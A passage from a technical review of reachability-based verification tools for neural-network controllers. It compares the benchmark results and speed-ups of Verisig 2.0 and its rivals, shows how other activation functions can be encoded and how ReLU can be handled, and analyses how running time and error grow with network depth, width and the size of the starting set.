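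| Task | Network | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores | Verisig 2.0, one core | Verisig | ReachNN\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | tanh, 2 × 20 | 38 | 48 | crashed | unknown |
| B1 | sigmoid, 2 × 20 | 40 | 49 | unknown | 69 |
| B2 | tanh, 2 × 20 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| B2 | sigmoid, 2 × 20 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 32 |
| B3 | tanh, 2 × 20 | 32 | 43 | 98 | 128 |
| B3 | sigmoid, 2 × 20 | 36 | 47 | 98 | 130 |
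| B4 | tanh, 2 × 20 | 9 | 11 | 23 | 20 |
| B4 | sigmoid, 2 × 20 | 10 | 12 | 24 | 20 |
| B5 | tanh, 3 × 100 | 48 | 168 | unknown | unknown |
| B5 | sigmoid, 3 × 100 | 51 | 196 | 1,063 | 31 |
| Tora | tanh, 3 × 20 | 43 | 70 | 134 | 2,524 |
| Tora | sigmoid, 3 × 20 | 50 | 83 | 136 | 13,402 |
| Cruise control | tanh, 3 × 20 | 529 | 1,512 | unknown | crashed |
| Mountain Car | sigmoid, 2 × 16 | 48 | 52 | 33 | not applicable |
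| Mountain Car | sigmoid, 2 × 200 | 1,241 | 4,311 | unknown | not applicable |
| Quadrotor | tanh, 2 × 20 | 636 | 697 | 703 | not applicable |
| Racing car | tanh, 2 × 64 | 3,411 | 3,654 | 52,021 | not applicable |

Verisig 2.0 verified 16 of the 17 networks, and the older version verified 11. ReachNN\* verified 9 of the 13 it could be applied to. NNV, the star-set tool, verified none of those 13 and crashed on both B4 networks. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to NNV being optimised for ReLU networks. They conclude from plots of the computed sets that Verisig 2.0 produced tighter sets than the other tools on every task. In B1, for instance, the sets from ReachNN\* eventually began to grow quickly, while those from Verisig 2.0 stayed small.

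The extra proofs are stronger evidence for the new techniques than the running times are, because using more cores can make a tool faster but not more accurate. Verisig 2.0 succeeded on five networks for which the older version returned "unknown" or crashed.

### Parallel execution and the headline speed-ups

Once a layer's input is known, its neurons don't depend on each other, so Verisig 2.0 can evaluate line 5 of the algorithm for each neuron on a separate core. The speedup depends on how much of the computing time goes to the network. With 40 cores, the tool ran 3.5 times as fast on the Mountain Car network with 200 neurons per layer and 3.8 times as fast on the sigmoid network of B5. It ran only 1.07 times as fast on the racing car, where most of the computing time goes to the plant and the LiDAR model.

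The abstract of the paper advertises speed-ups of up to 21 times over Verisig and 268 times over ReachNN\*. Both figures use the times on 40 cores:

| Comparison | Rival's time | Speed-up, 40 cores | Speed-up, one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisig, on the sigmoid network of B5 | 1,063 s | 21 | 5 |
| ReachNN\*, on the sigmoid network of Tora | 13,402 s | 268 | 161 |

Much of the older Verisig's 21-fold disadvantage is due to hardware, because it cannot run in parallel. Ivanov and colleagues consider the 40-core comparison with ReachNN\* fair because that tool can use a graphics processor. Both figures are also the most favourable to Verisig 2.0 in the table. On one core, Verisig 2.0 was about twice as fast as its predecessor on B3, B4 and Tora, and no faster on the quadrotor.

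In two cases, another tool was faster than Verisig 2.0 even when Verisig 2.0 ran on 40 cores. The older Verisig took 33 seconds on the small Mountain Car network, while Verisig 2.0 took 48. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the network's size, since most of the computation goes to the plant. ReachNN\* verified the sigmoid network of B5 in 31 seconds, while Verisig 2.0 took 51. B5 has only three state variables, and ReachNN\* samples the inputs, which works best when there are few of them.

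No tool verified the tanh network of B2, but POLAR later proved the property in 3 seconds. Huang and colleagues also report that ReachNN\* proved it in 75 seconds, although the same tool had returned "unknown" for Ivanov and colleagues. Huang and colleagues reran Verisig 2.0 on 14 of the 17 networks, using one core of a slower processor, with the same successes and failures as before. It took between 1.25 and 1.6 times as long as in the original table, except on cruise control, where it took 3.3 times as long.

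### Which version of Verisig was the baseline?

Ivanov and colleagues write that their baseline also propagates Taylor models through the network, so it is presumably the Taylor-model version of Verisig. The 33-second running time for Mountain Car is consistent with that version's earlier running times.

The 52,021 seconds for the racing car conflict with the times of under an hour that Ivanov and colleagues reported in the journal paper, and neither paper explains the mismatch. Verisig 2.0 took 3,411 seconds, which is 15 times as fast as 52,021 seconds but hardly an improvement on an hour. Whether it made any progress on this task therefore depends on which baseline is used.

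On cruise control, Verisig 2.0 was more precise than Taylor-model Verisig but no faster. Running on one core, it proved the much stricter property about the final speeds in about the time Taylor-model Verisig took to prove the minimum gap.

The list of benchmarks probably contains a misprint for this task. It gives the friction term as $v^2/1000$, while the journal paper has $0.0001\,v^2$. With the larger value, the front vehicle would slow to about 21.4 metres per second and miss the goal region, which begins at 22.81.

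## Which activation functions the method admits

All the controllers described so far use sigmoid or tanh neurons. Verisig 2.0 still supports only these two functions, but the underlying mathematics also works for others. The original Verisig needs an activation function that solves a differential equation Flow\* can integrate, if necessary with helper variables that have their own equations. To use a polynomial of order $k$, Taylor-model Verisig and Verisig 2.0 instead need a function that is differentiable $k + 1$ times and whose $(k+1)$th derivative they can bound over the whole pre-activation interval. Several other smooth functions meet both the differential-equation and the derivative requirements, but ReLU meets neither.

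### Differential equations with helper variables

Ivanov and colleagues give differential equations only for sigmoid and tanh, and report no implementation of the other encodings. The encodings below follow from the same construction, which replaces $z$ by $tz$, differentiates with respect to $t$, and adds a helper variable for anything the existing variables cannot express.

Softplus, $\ln(1 + e^z)$, is a smoothed version of ReLU. Its derivative is

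$$\frac{e^z}{1 + e^z} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} = \sigma(z).$$

The proxy $s = \ln(1 + e^{tz})$ therefore changes at the rate $z\,\sigma(tz)$. This is not a polynomial in $s$ and $z$, but it becomes one if a helper $h = \sigma(tz)$ runs alongside:

$$\dot s = z\,h, \qquad \dot h = z\,h\,(1 - h), \qquad s(0) = \ln 2, \quad h(0) = \tfrac12.$$

With $z = 1$, for example, $s$ rises from 0.693 to 1.313, which is $\ln(1 + e)$.

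GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is smaller than that input. It equals $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The derivative of $\Phi$ is the density $\varphi(z) = e^{-z^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and the derivative of $\varphi$ is $-z\,\varphi(z)$. Let $P = \Phi(tz)$, $q = \varphi(tz)$ and $G = tz\,P$. The chain and product rules give

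$$\dot P = z\,q, \qquad \dot q = -t z^2 q, \qquad \dot G = z\,P + t z^2 q,$$

with $P(0) = \frac12$, $q(0) = 1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ and $G(0) = 0$. The clock $t$ is already a variable of the automaton, so all three right-hand sides are polynomials.

Three more functions work in the same way:

| Function | Flow | Values at $t = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Swish, $z\,\sigma(z)$ | $\dot w = z\,h + z\,w\,(1 - h)$, $\dot h = z\,h\,(1 - h)$ | $w = 0$, $h = \frac12$ |
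| Arctangent | $\dot A = z\,r$, $\dot r = -2 t z^2 r^2$ | $A = 0$, $r = 1$ |
| Sine | $\dot S = z\,C$, $\dot C = -z\,S$ | $S = 0$, $C = 1$ |

Each helper adds a variable per neuron, so a Softplus layer needs $3N$ variables, while a sigmoid layer needs $2N$. Swish can avoid the extra variables because the automaton can run the sigmoid flow and multiply the result by $z$ in the reset.

The encoding also has to match the function the controller's software computes. The documentation for the neural network library Flux, *Activation Functions from NNlib.jl*, lists an alternative GELU, $z\,\sigma\big(\sqrt{8/\pi}\,(z + 0.044715\,z^3)\big)$. At $z = 2.7$ it differs from the exact GELU by about 0.0005, so a proof for one version does not automatically hold for the other.

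### Derivatives and their bounds

All five functions are infinitely differentiable, and bounding their derivatives takes little new work. The first derivative of Softplus is the sigmoid, so the table of Eulerian numbers supplies all the later ones. For Swish, the product rule gives

$$\frac{d^n}{dz^n}\,z\,\sigma(z) = z\,\sigma^{(n)}(z) + n\,\sigma^{(n-1)}(z),$$

and interval arithmetic can bound the right-hand side.

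The activation functions differ in how wide an interval a Taylor polynomial can approximate accurately. For an interval centred on 0, raising the polynomial's order eventually reduces the error for Softplus and Swish only if the half-width is below $\pi$, the same limit as for the sigmoid. For the arctangent the limit is 1, because its derivative $1/(1 + z^2)$ becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers $\pm i$. Sine and GELU have no limit.

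ReLU is differentiable everywhere except at $z = 0$, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Zhang, Lu and Zhao (2023), in *Deep Network Approximation*, call such a point a kink and extend the term to points where a higher derivative jumps. ELU, which in its standard form equals $z$ for $z \ge 0$ and $e^z - 1$ for $z < 0$, has a kink of this kind. Its slope is continuous, but its second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 at $z = 0$, so Taylor's theorem does not apply there, even for a first-order polynomial.

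A kink in the activation function matters only if the pre-activation interval contains it. A ReLU neuron with $z \in [0.9, 1.4]$ outputs $z$, and its Taylor model needs no remainder.

### ReLU as a switching system

A hybrid automaton can represent ReLU exactly with two modes per neuron. The proxy $p = \max(0, tz)$ has the flow $\dot p = z$ in the mode for $z \ge 0$ and $\dot p = 0$ in the mode for $z \le 0$.

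The neurons of a layer run at the same time, so each mode of the layer has to specify the case for every neuron. Two neurons need four modes, with the flows $(0, 0)$, $(z_1, 0)$, $(0, z_2)$ and $(z_1, z_2)$. A layer of $N$ such neurons can need $2^N$ modes, which is 1,048,576 for $N = 20$, while a sigmoid layer of any width needs one.

Many of these modes may be unreachable. In a first layer with two inputs, each neuron switches along a straight line in the input plane, so 20 neurons divide the plane into at most $1 + 20 + 190 = 211$ regions. But if a layer has at least as many inputs as neurons, every combination can occur. Handling the neurons one after another reduces the number of modes to $2N$, but a tool may still have to follow $2^N$ paths through them. Later layers and control samples multiply the paths further.

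This case analysis can be practical for a network by itself. *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations* (2017) describes a method that computes the exact output set as a union of polyhedra by working through the cases of each layer. In a closed loop, however, Flow\* would have to propagate every piece through the plant's nonlinear dynamics or merge the pieces, which gives a larger set.

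### Replacing ReLU by a smooth function

In the journal paper, Ivanov and colleagues suggest approximating ReLU by a smooth function such as Swish and then using Taylor models. A proof for the original network also needs a bound on the difference between ReLU and the smooth function.

That difference is easy to bound for one neuron. With a sharpness parameter $\beta > 0$, Swish becomes $z\,\sigma(\beta z)$, and

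$$\max(0, z) - z\,\sigma(\beta z) = \frac{|z|}{1 + e^{\beta |z|}}.$$

The right-hand side lies between 0 and $0.279/\beta$, so a sound analysis can add the interval $[0,\, 0.279/\beta]$ to the remainder of each neuron. A large $\beta$ makes this interval small, but it also bends the function more sharply near 0 and lowers the limit on the half-width to $\pi/\beta$.

Suppose a ReLU controller has two hidden layers of 20 neurons, a linear output and weights of magnitude 0.5 after the first layer. Let $\delta = 0.279/\beta$ be the error of one neuron. The outputs of the first layer are off by at most $\delta$. Each neuron in the second layer sums 20 of these errors, each multiplied by 0.5, and adds its own, so its output is off by at most $11\delta$. The linear output adds no error of its own, so the control command is off by at most $20 \times 0.5 \times 11\delta = 110\delta$. Guaranteeing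 an error below 0.01 requires a $\beta$ of about 3,070, and Taylor series centred on 0 then converge only for $|z| < 0.001$. These bounds are pessimistic because they assume that all errors add up in the worst direction, but a closer substitute is still harder to expand.

The closed-loop analysis in *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* (2023) replaces the ReLU neurons of an existing controller with Softplus neurons to satisfy a smoothness assumption. It then predicts reachable sets over 4 seconds in steps of 0.25 seconds, and these sets describe only the Softplus controller.

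### Replacing the whole network

In 2019 Ivanov and colleagues proposed approximating networks that use other activation functions by sigmoid networks "with analytically bounded error". Verisig could then analyse arbitrary networks.

For a sound proof, the bound $\varepsilon$ has to satisfy

$$|h(y) - \tilde h(y)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every measurement } y \text{ in a region } Y,$$

where $h$ is the original network and $\tilde h$ the sigmoid network. The tool would then let the control input be anything in $\tilde h(y) + [-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$ at each sample, and check that the measurements never leave $Y$. A small average error on test data is not enough, because the feedback loop could visit exactly those states where the two networks disagree.

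Zhang, Lu and Zhao prove that a sigmoid network with three times the width and twice the depth of a ReLU network can approximate it as closely as desired on a bounded input set. For example, a ReLU controller with two hidden layers of 64 neurons could be approximated by a sigmoid network with four hidden layers of 192. Softplus, GELU and Swish networks can do the same at the ReLU network's original size.

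Bournez and colleagues show how to approximate, to within any chosen error $\varepsilon$, ReLU networks in which each layer changes only one of its values. They replace one layer at a time, using two additional neurons per layer, and then bound how the errors accumulate through the network. The construction takes time polynomial in the size of the network and in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so each further digit of accuracy takes little extra computation. They use it to study how hard verification is, and do not verify a controller with it. The theorem also does not establish whether the new network's weights would be small enough for Taylor models to work well. Neither of Ivanov and colleagues' proposals is part of their published method, Verisig 2.0.

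### How much the restriction matters

Verisig excludes ReLU, which Ivanov and colleagues call "arguably the most common activation function in use today". *ReachNN* (2019) reports three test controllers that combine ReLU and tanh neurons. Neither Verisig nor Sherlock, the ReLU tool based on the work of Dutta and colleagues, could analyse any of them.

The designer of a new controller can choose its activation functions before training and make ease of verification a design requirement. The Verisig case studies support this for small controllers.

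The reply is weaker for deep networks. Training adjusts each weight using a gradient that passes back through the layers, and every sigmoid layer multiplies this gradient by a slope of at most 0.25. After ten layers, these slopes alone shrink the gradient by a factor of at least a million, although large weights can compensate. ReLU avoids this reduction wherever its input is positive, which Zhang, Lu and Zhao give as a reason for its popularity. GELU is a smooth alternative that works in large networks, including the language models BERT and GPT-3. A designer who wants smooth neurons could therefore use GELU in principle, but would have to extend Verisig first. Someone who has to verify an existing ReLU controller does not have this choice.

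### Enclosures that need no derivatives

A neuron's polynomial and error bound can come from sources other than Taylor's theorem. For example, the polynomial $z/2 + z^2/2$ approximates ReLU on $[-1, 1]$ with a remainder in $[0, 0.125]$. Using the second-order Taylor polynomial of Swish, $z/2 + z^2/4$, gives a remainder in $[0, 0.25]$, which is twice as wide.

Bernstein polynomials give such enclosures systematically. They combine values of the function at evenly spaced points, so the function only has to be continuous. The values of ReLU at −1, 0 and 1 give $(1 + z)^2/4$, which exceeds ReLU by at most 0.25 on $[-1, 1]$.

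Huang and colleagues construct such a polynomial for each neuron and bound its error by sampling. They divide the interval into $m$ equal pieces, take the largest error at the midpoints, and add $L/m$ times the length of the interval, where $L$ is the function's steepest slope. The added term covers the points between samples, because a Bernstein polynomial is never steeper than the function it approximates. For the ReLU example with $m = 100$, the largest sampled error is 0.245 and the added term is 0.02, so the remainder is $\pm 0.265$. Since each neuron has one pre-activation, the number of samples per neuron does not depend on how many inputs the network has.

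A Bernstein polynomial can be less accurate than a Taylor expansion of the same order, although Huang and colleagues state that it is always more accurate. For the sigmoid neuron with $z \in [0.9, 1.4]$, the second-order Bernstein polynomial is off by about 0.0015 at the midpoint, more than ten times the largest error of the Taylor polynomial. Bernstein polynomials have the advantage on wide intervals, where a Taylor series may diverge, because they never leave the range of the function.

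Straight lines are simpler still. If $z$ lies in $[l, u]$ with $l < 0 < u$, then

$$\lambda z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \lambda z - \lambda l, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u - l}.$$

On $[-1, 1]$, the lines $z/2$ and $z/2 + 0.5$ enclose ReLU. Similar lines bound sigmoid and tanh, so the same procedure can handle a network that mixes them with ReLU. Because the lines ignore curvature, they take little compute to propagate but are less precise on wide intervals.

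Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, simulate the closed loop from selected starting states instead of approximating the neurons. They bound the outcomes in between with a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the outcome can change with the starting state. This works for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and mixtures of them. On one benchmark with a mixed ReLU and tanh controller, their tool was more than 100 times as fast as ReachNN\*. But it estimates the Lipschitz constant from the simulated outcomes and multiplies it by a safety factor, so the computed bounds can miss reachable states if the outcome changes faster between two simulated starting states than this estimate allows.

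## How cost and error grow with depth, width and the starting set

A sigmoid or tanh network can still be too large for Verisig, either because the analysis takes too long or because the computed sets become too loose for a proof. In published tests, running time grew in proportion to the number of layers, but the error in these sets can at least double with each layer.

### Running time against depth

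In 2019 Ivanov and colleagues trained Mountain Car controllers with 2 to 10 layers and 16, 32, 64 or 128 neurons per layer. They counted a network as trained if it earned a reward of at least 90 in most test episodes. For each network, they measured how long Verisig took to bound the command for a car at rest between $s = -0.52$ and $s = -0.5$. This test covered a single evaluation of the network and did not include the plant.

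They compared Verisig with a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an approach that Dutta and colleagues had suggested. It encloses each sigmoid between piecewise linear functions with about 100 pieces, a number that Ivanov and colleagues chose to give both methods a similar approximation error. Each piece $j$ covers an interval $[l_j, u_j]$ of pre-activations and has a variable $b_j$ that is either 0 or 1. Exactly one $b_j$ per neuron must equal 1. The constraint

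$$l_j - M(1 - b_j) \;\le\; z \;\le\; u_j + M(1 - b_j)$$

then forces $z$ into the interval of the chosen piece. For all other pieces $b_j = 0$, and a sufficiently large constant $M$ makes the constraint irrelevant. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, searches for the smallest and largest output that satisfy all the constraints.

Verisig's running time grew linearly with the number of layers at every width. The MILP was faster for small networks and for wide networks with few layers, but its running time grew exponentially with depth. Two layers of 16 neurons need 3,200 binary variables. Each additional layer adds 1,600 more and multiplies the number of possible combinations of pieces by $100^{16} = 10^{32}$. Gurobi can rule out most of these combinations without examining them individually, but the number it can rule out depends on the network.

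The MILP's running time is hard to predict. With 64 neurons per layer, Gurobi solved the nine-layer problem much faster than the eight-layer one. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that Gurobi exploited some special feature of the nine-layer problem, and they warn against relying on the MILP's short running times because nobody knows which network will trigger the worst case.

### Running time against width

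In the journal paper, Ivanov and colleagues repeated the test with Taylor-model Verisig and a slightly different starting range, from −0.5 to −0.48. The new version was about as fast as the MILP on small networks, where the MILP had been faster in 2019. As the networks grew, the MILP eventually became slower than even the original Verisig. The runtime of both Verisig versions again grew linearly with depth.

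They also trained networks with two layers and between 100 and 1,000 neurons per layer. The running time of all three methods grew faster than linearly on these networks. The MILP sometimes handled even the widest networks, but Taylor-model Verisig was generally faster and more predictable. Memory use rose substantially because a network with two layers of 1,000 neurons has more than a million parameters.

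The Verisig 2.0 paper reports a similar comparison for the full closed loop. On one core, verifying a Mountain Car controller took 52 seconds with two layers of 16 neurons and 4,311 seconds with two layers of 200. Running time grew 83-fold for a 12.5-fold increase in width. Most of the 52 seconds went to the plant, so if the plant took about as long in both runs, the time spent on the network grew much more than 83-fold.

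### Where the time goes

Computation grows linearly with depth when all layers have the same width, because each layer needs roughly the same amount of work. The original Verisig integrates every layer from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$, and Taylor-model Verisig expands every layer's activation functions.

Increasing width adds more computation than increasing depth because every neuron in a layer receives the output of every neuron in the previous one. The weight matrix between two layers of $N$ neurons has $N^2$ entries, which is 256 for $N = 16$ and 40,000 for $N = 200$. In the original Verisig, the automaton also has $2N$ network variables, which Flow\* must update at every integration step.

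The cost of each operation also depends on the number of terms in the polynomials, which is at most $m = \binom{n+k}{k}$ for degree $k$ in $n$ variables. Chen and colleagues define the polynomials in Flow\* over the initial conditions and time, so $n$ does not include the $2N$ network variables. If it did, $m$ would be enormous for any realistic network. Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2016), in *Decomposed Reachability Analysis for Nonlinear Systems*, likewise describe a polynomial in the $n$ variables of the starting set, and add that its size can be exponential in $n$.

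In the original Verisig, the proxies and pre-activations appear as variables within each integration step until Flow\* substitutes the previous Taylor model. The network variables start from fixed values or from measurements of the plant, so they add no uncertainty of their own.

A wider network therefore needs more polynomials, but the polynomials don't have to be larger. For Taylor-model Verisig, a rough count for one layer is

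$$N^2 m + N(k-1)\,m^2.$$

The first term counts the operations for the weighted sums. The second is an upper limit on the operations for substituting the pre-activations into the neurons' polynomials, which takes $k - 1$ multiplications per neuron. With two uncertain starting variables and order 4, $m = 15$, and the weighted sums need more operations than the substitutions once a layer has more than about 45 neurons. Above that width, doubling the number of neurons roughly quadruples the work. This count excludes interval bounds and memory access, but it agrees with the faster-than-linear growth in the tests.

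Shrink wrapping can increase the number of variables. The quadrotor from the earlier case study has six state variables, two of which are uncertain at the start. If Verisig 2.0 replaces all six with a box, the new polynomials have six variables instead of two, and the maximum number of terms at order 4 rises from 15 to 210.

### Larger starting sets and running time

To test the effect of the starting set, Ivanov and colleagues enlarged it in nine steps. For Mountain Car, step $i$ had the ranges

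$$s \in [-0.5 - 0.005\,i,\; -0.5 + 0.005\,i], \qquad v \in [-0.001\,i,\; 0.001\,i].$$

By the ninth step, the position could vary by 0.09 and the velocity by 0.018. All three methods were run on two networks with two layers each, one with 16 neurons per layer and the other with 128.

The running times of both Verisig versions changed little as the starting set widened. The MILP's running time remained comparable to Taylor-model Verisig's on the small network, but on the larger one it rose sharply and eventually exceeded the original Verisig's. This is probably because a wider range of pre-activations covers more of the 100 linear pieces, which gives Gurobi more combinations to search. A Taylor model stores the same kind of polynomial whether the starting range is wide or narrow.

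The second test used the adaptive cruise control network. At step $i$, the front vehicle's position could deviate from its central value by up to $0.2\,i$ metres, the follower's by up to $0.1\,i$ metres, and each speed by up to $0.01\,i$ metres per second. The volume of this four-dimensional set grows by a factor of $9^4 = 6{,}561$ from the first step to the ninth. Verisig's running times again changed little. The MILP took more than an hour for most of the nine sets, and Ivanov and colleagues stopped some runs after 24 hours.

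These tests also covered only the network. In a closed loop, a larger starting set can take longer to analyze because it may reach a guard that a smaller set would miss, and Flow\* then has to follow several branches.

### How an error grows from layer to layer

Running time is a poor guide to the quality of the result, because an interval of ±10 is as easy to store and add as one of ±0.000001. To see how depth affects the error, let $r_i$ be the vector of error bounds for the neurons in layer $i$. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies the incoming errors by its weights and adds the products. In the worst case, the products all have the same sign, so the pre-activations can be off by up to $|W_{i+1}|\,r_i$, where $|W_{i+1}|$ contains the absolute values of the weights.

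The activation function then scales this error. By the mean value theorem,

$$|a(z + e) - a(z)| \le S\,|e|,$$

where $S$ is the function's steepest slope, $\frac14$ for the sigmoid and 1 for tanh. If $\varepsilon_{i+1}$ is the error that the layer's own polynomial approximation adds, this gives the recursion

$$r_{i+1} \le S\,|W_{i+1}|\,r_i + \varepsilon_{i+1}.$$

If every neuron has 16 inputs and every weight has magnitude 0.5, a sigmoid layer multiplies the incoming error by $\frac14 \cdot 16 \cdot 0.5 = 2$, and a tanh layer multiplies it by 8.

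| Layers | Growth factor, sigmoid | Growth factor, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 32,768 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.07 billion |

The errors that the layers add themselves grow in the same way, except that an error from a later layer passes through fewer layers. If each of ten sigmoid layers adds an error of $\varepsilon$, the total is

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^9) = 1{,}023\,\varepsilon.$$

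An approximation error of 0.00001 per neuron can therefore become an error of about 0.01 after the tenth layer.

Width affects error growth through the number of inputs to each layer, $N$. With 128 inputs and the same weights, a single sigmoid layer multiplies the error by 16. In practice, wider networks usually have smaller weights, because common initialisation methods scale weights in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. If training preserves this scale, the growth factor per layer increases with $\sqrt{N}$, so quadrupling the width doubles the factor.

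The recursion limits how far inherited errors can move the outputs. Taylor-model arithmetic may compute remainders larger than this limit, because it bounds the terms of the expansion separately. For example, with a second-order expansion of the sigmoid around 1 and pre-activations between 0 and 2, it multiplies a small incoming remainder by up to $0.197 + 0.091 = 0.288$, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25.

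### Why the real error is usually smaller

The recursion assumes that every neuron operates at its steepest slope, which is rarely true of a whole network. In the example with 16 inputs, a layer shrinks the error if its slopes are below $\frac18$, which happens when the pre-activations are more than about 1.8 from zero for sigmoid, or 1.7 for tanh.

The other assumption is that all errors add up in the same direction. If the signs of the errors and weights were random, 16 errors of size $r$ would typically combine to about $\sqrt{16} \cdot 0.5\,r = 2r$ instead of $8r$. The sigmoid would reduce this to at most $0.5r$, so the typical error would halve with every layer. A tool that stores remainders as intervals cannot use this cancellation, because a proof must also cover the unlikely case where all errors add up. After ten layers, the guaranteed bound would exceed the typical error by a factor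 of $4^{10}$, or about a million.

Interval arithmetic also doesn't account for guaranteed cancellations, as when a layer subtracts the outputs of two neurons that carry the same error. Chen and Sankaranarayanan address this problem for differential equations. Their method keeps the errors from earlier time steps in symbolic form, rather than enclosing them in a new box after every step, and multiplies the linear parts of the steps together before computing a bound. In one of their examples, a chemical oscillator with slightly uncertain parameters, the standard Flow\* method failed at time 4.44 of a planned 10 because the remainders had grown too large. With steps a tenth as long and polynomials of order 7 instead of 6, it ran for 182 seconds and still failed at 4.51, because most of the error came from the way it accumulated.

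Verisig 2.0 applies shrink wrapping to the plant's state, which can limit how much the remainders grow from one control sample to the next. Within a single evaluation of a deep network, however, the remainders still pass through every layer.

### The errors measured in the tests

In the journal paper's tests with larger starting sets, Ivanov and colleagues measured error as well as running time. They used the remainder of the network's output as the error for Verisig. The MILP produces only an output range, so they measured its error by comparing that range with the one found by sampling the network's inputs.

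On the Mountain Car network with 16 neurons per layer, the MILP's error was comparable to the remainder of Taylor-model Verisig, but on the network with 128 neurons per layer, it was significantly larger than the remainder of either Verisig version. The recursion suggests this is because the MILP's error grows with width. With 100 pieces, the error is about 0.0001 per sigmoid. If all weights after the first layer had magnitude 0.5, the accumulated error before the output neuron applies tanh could reach 0.0024 with two layers of 16 neurons and 0.11 with two layers of 128.

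Verisig's remainders grow through the same layers, but they can start much smaller. A second-order Taylor polynomial of the sigmoid has an error below 0.0001 whenever the half-width of the pre-activation interval is below about 0.17. The remainders of both Verisig versions increased as the starting set grew, but Taylor-model Verisig's were consistently much smaller than the original's.

In the cruise control test, the MILP's error was about ten times that of Taylor-model Verisig on the sets where Gurobi finished. The MILP had a further disadvantage because it took its inputs as separate intervals. In the largest set, each vehicle's speed varies by ±0.09 metres per second, so the relative speed varies by ±0.18. Treating the follower's speed and the relative speed as independent allows front-vehicle speeds that vary by ±0.27, three times the real range. A Taylor model preserves the relation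 between these inputs. Ivanov and colleagues note that this problem grows with the number of inputs, so they did not apply the MILP to the racing car, which has 21 LiDAR rays.

The two error measures are not equivalent, and Ivanov and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison is difficult. A Taylor model's remainder excludes any overestimation introduced when a tool later bounds the polynomial. The remainder is also a guaranteed bound on the error, so it may be larger than the actual error.

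None of these error measurements varied the depth. Verisig 2.0's remainders come closer to testing the recursion, though only for networks of different sizes on a single task. Ivanov and colleagues plotted the remainder of the car's position over time on Mountain Car and found that it grew significantly faster with the larger network. They caution that remainder growth alone may mislead, because it also depends on the size and shape of the true reachable sets. Even if two trained networks have the same size, the one that steers the car through a wider range of states will usually produce larger remainders.

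Shrink wrapping makes the plot even harder to interpret, because it resets the remainder to zero while the error remains in the polynomial. The effect of a remainder also depends on the plant. In Mountain Car, an error of 0.01 in the command changes the velocity by only 0.000015 per step. Repeated at every step, this error would shift the position by about 0.07 after 100 steps, ignoring the slope of the hill and the controller's corrections. A plant that responds more strongly to its commands would tolerate much less error.

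Ivanov and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of network size to future work. They propose studying how size, number of layers, and the magnitude and direction of the weights affect how easy a network is to verify. The recursion includes the weights' magnitudes but not their directions, which determine how much of the actual error cancels.

### The cost of splitting the starting set

Dividing the starting set into pieces reduces each $\varepsilon$ and, through the recursion, the error at the output. With second-order polynomials, halving every range in the starting set divides each $\varepsilon$ by about eight. In the example with ten sigmoid layers, this lowers the error from 0.01 to about 0.0013.

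This gain from splitting the starting set is enough to offset three additional sigmoid layers, each of which doubles the error, or one additional tanh layer. Splitting does not reduce errors that don't depend on the set's width, such as a fixed allowance for sensor noise.

The disadvantage of splitting the starting set is that dividing each of $n$ ranges into $q$ parts gives $q^n$ pieces. Chen and colleagues avoid subdividing the state space because the computation required often grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Verisig's network analysis takes about as long on a small piece as on a large one, so halving four ranges makes the total running time roughly 16 times as long, unless the smaller pieces avoid branches in the plant. Different machines can work on different pieces, but this does not reduce the total computation.

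Raising the polynomial order is an alternative to splitting. The table compares the maximum number of terms at orders 3 and 4 with the number of pieces from halving every range once.

| Uncertain variables | Terms, order 3 | Terms, order 4 | Pieces after halving every range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 4 |
| 4 | 35 | 70 | 16 |
| 6 | 84 | 210 | 64 |
| 12 | 455 | 1,820 | 4,096 |

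With six uncertain variables, moving from order 3 to order 4 multiplies the number of terms by 2.5 and the computation needed to multiply two polynomials by at most about six. Halving every variable's range instead creates 64 pieces. When many variables are uncertain, raising the order therefore usually takes less computation, as long as the Taylor series converges over the whole interval.

Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe a similar choice for differential equations. A tool can represent the starting set by an interval, which keeps its polynomials small because time is their only variable. But such a tool tracks large starting sets poorly and has to divide them, which often takes much longer than computing with Taylor models. They also report that many methods for nonlinear systems fail beyond five to eight state variables.

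Splitting only the variables that cause most of the error can keep the number of pieces manageable. In the cruise control task, where uncertainty in speed mattered most, halving only the two speed ranges would give four pieces instead of 16.

### Linear time in depth

Ivanov and colleagues' claim that Verisig scales linearly with the number of layers refers to the time it takes to bound the output of one network evaluation at a fixed width. Their tests support this well for networks of up to ten layers. Only the car's position was uncertain in these tests, so the polynomials had few terms. More uncertain variables would make every layer take longer, but the total time should still be proportional to the number of layers as long as the order of the polynomials stays the same.

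Deep networks remain hard to verify despite this result. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm proved that bounding a network's output to within a fixed tolerance is NP-complete even with six neurons per layer. Verisig can finish in linear time because it does not have to meet any tolerance and can return "unknown". Given enough time, the MILP finds the exact extremes of its piecewise linear model, and finer pieces bring that model as close to the network as required. This guarantee accounts for part of the MILP's exponential running time.

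To keep the error constant as a network gets deeper, Verisig needs smaller starting sets or higher-order polynomials. If the error doubles with each layer and the polynomials are of second order, adding three layers requires halving the starting range of every variable. With four uncertain variables, that multiplies the number of pieces by 16. The total time for a proof would therefore grow exponentially with depth, even though the time per piece grows linearly. Real networks may do much better than this worst case, but the closed-loop proofs in the three main Verisig papers all use controllers with two or three hidden layers, so the effect of greater depth on a complete proof is largely untested.

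## Sigmoid and tanh controllers in other verification tools, 2019 to 2026

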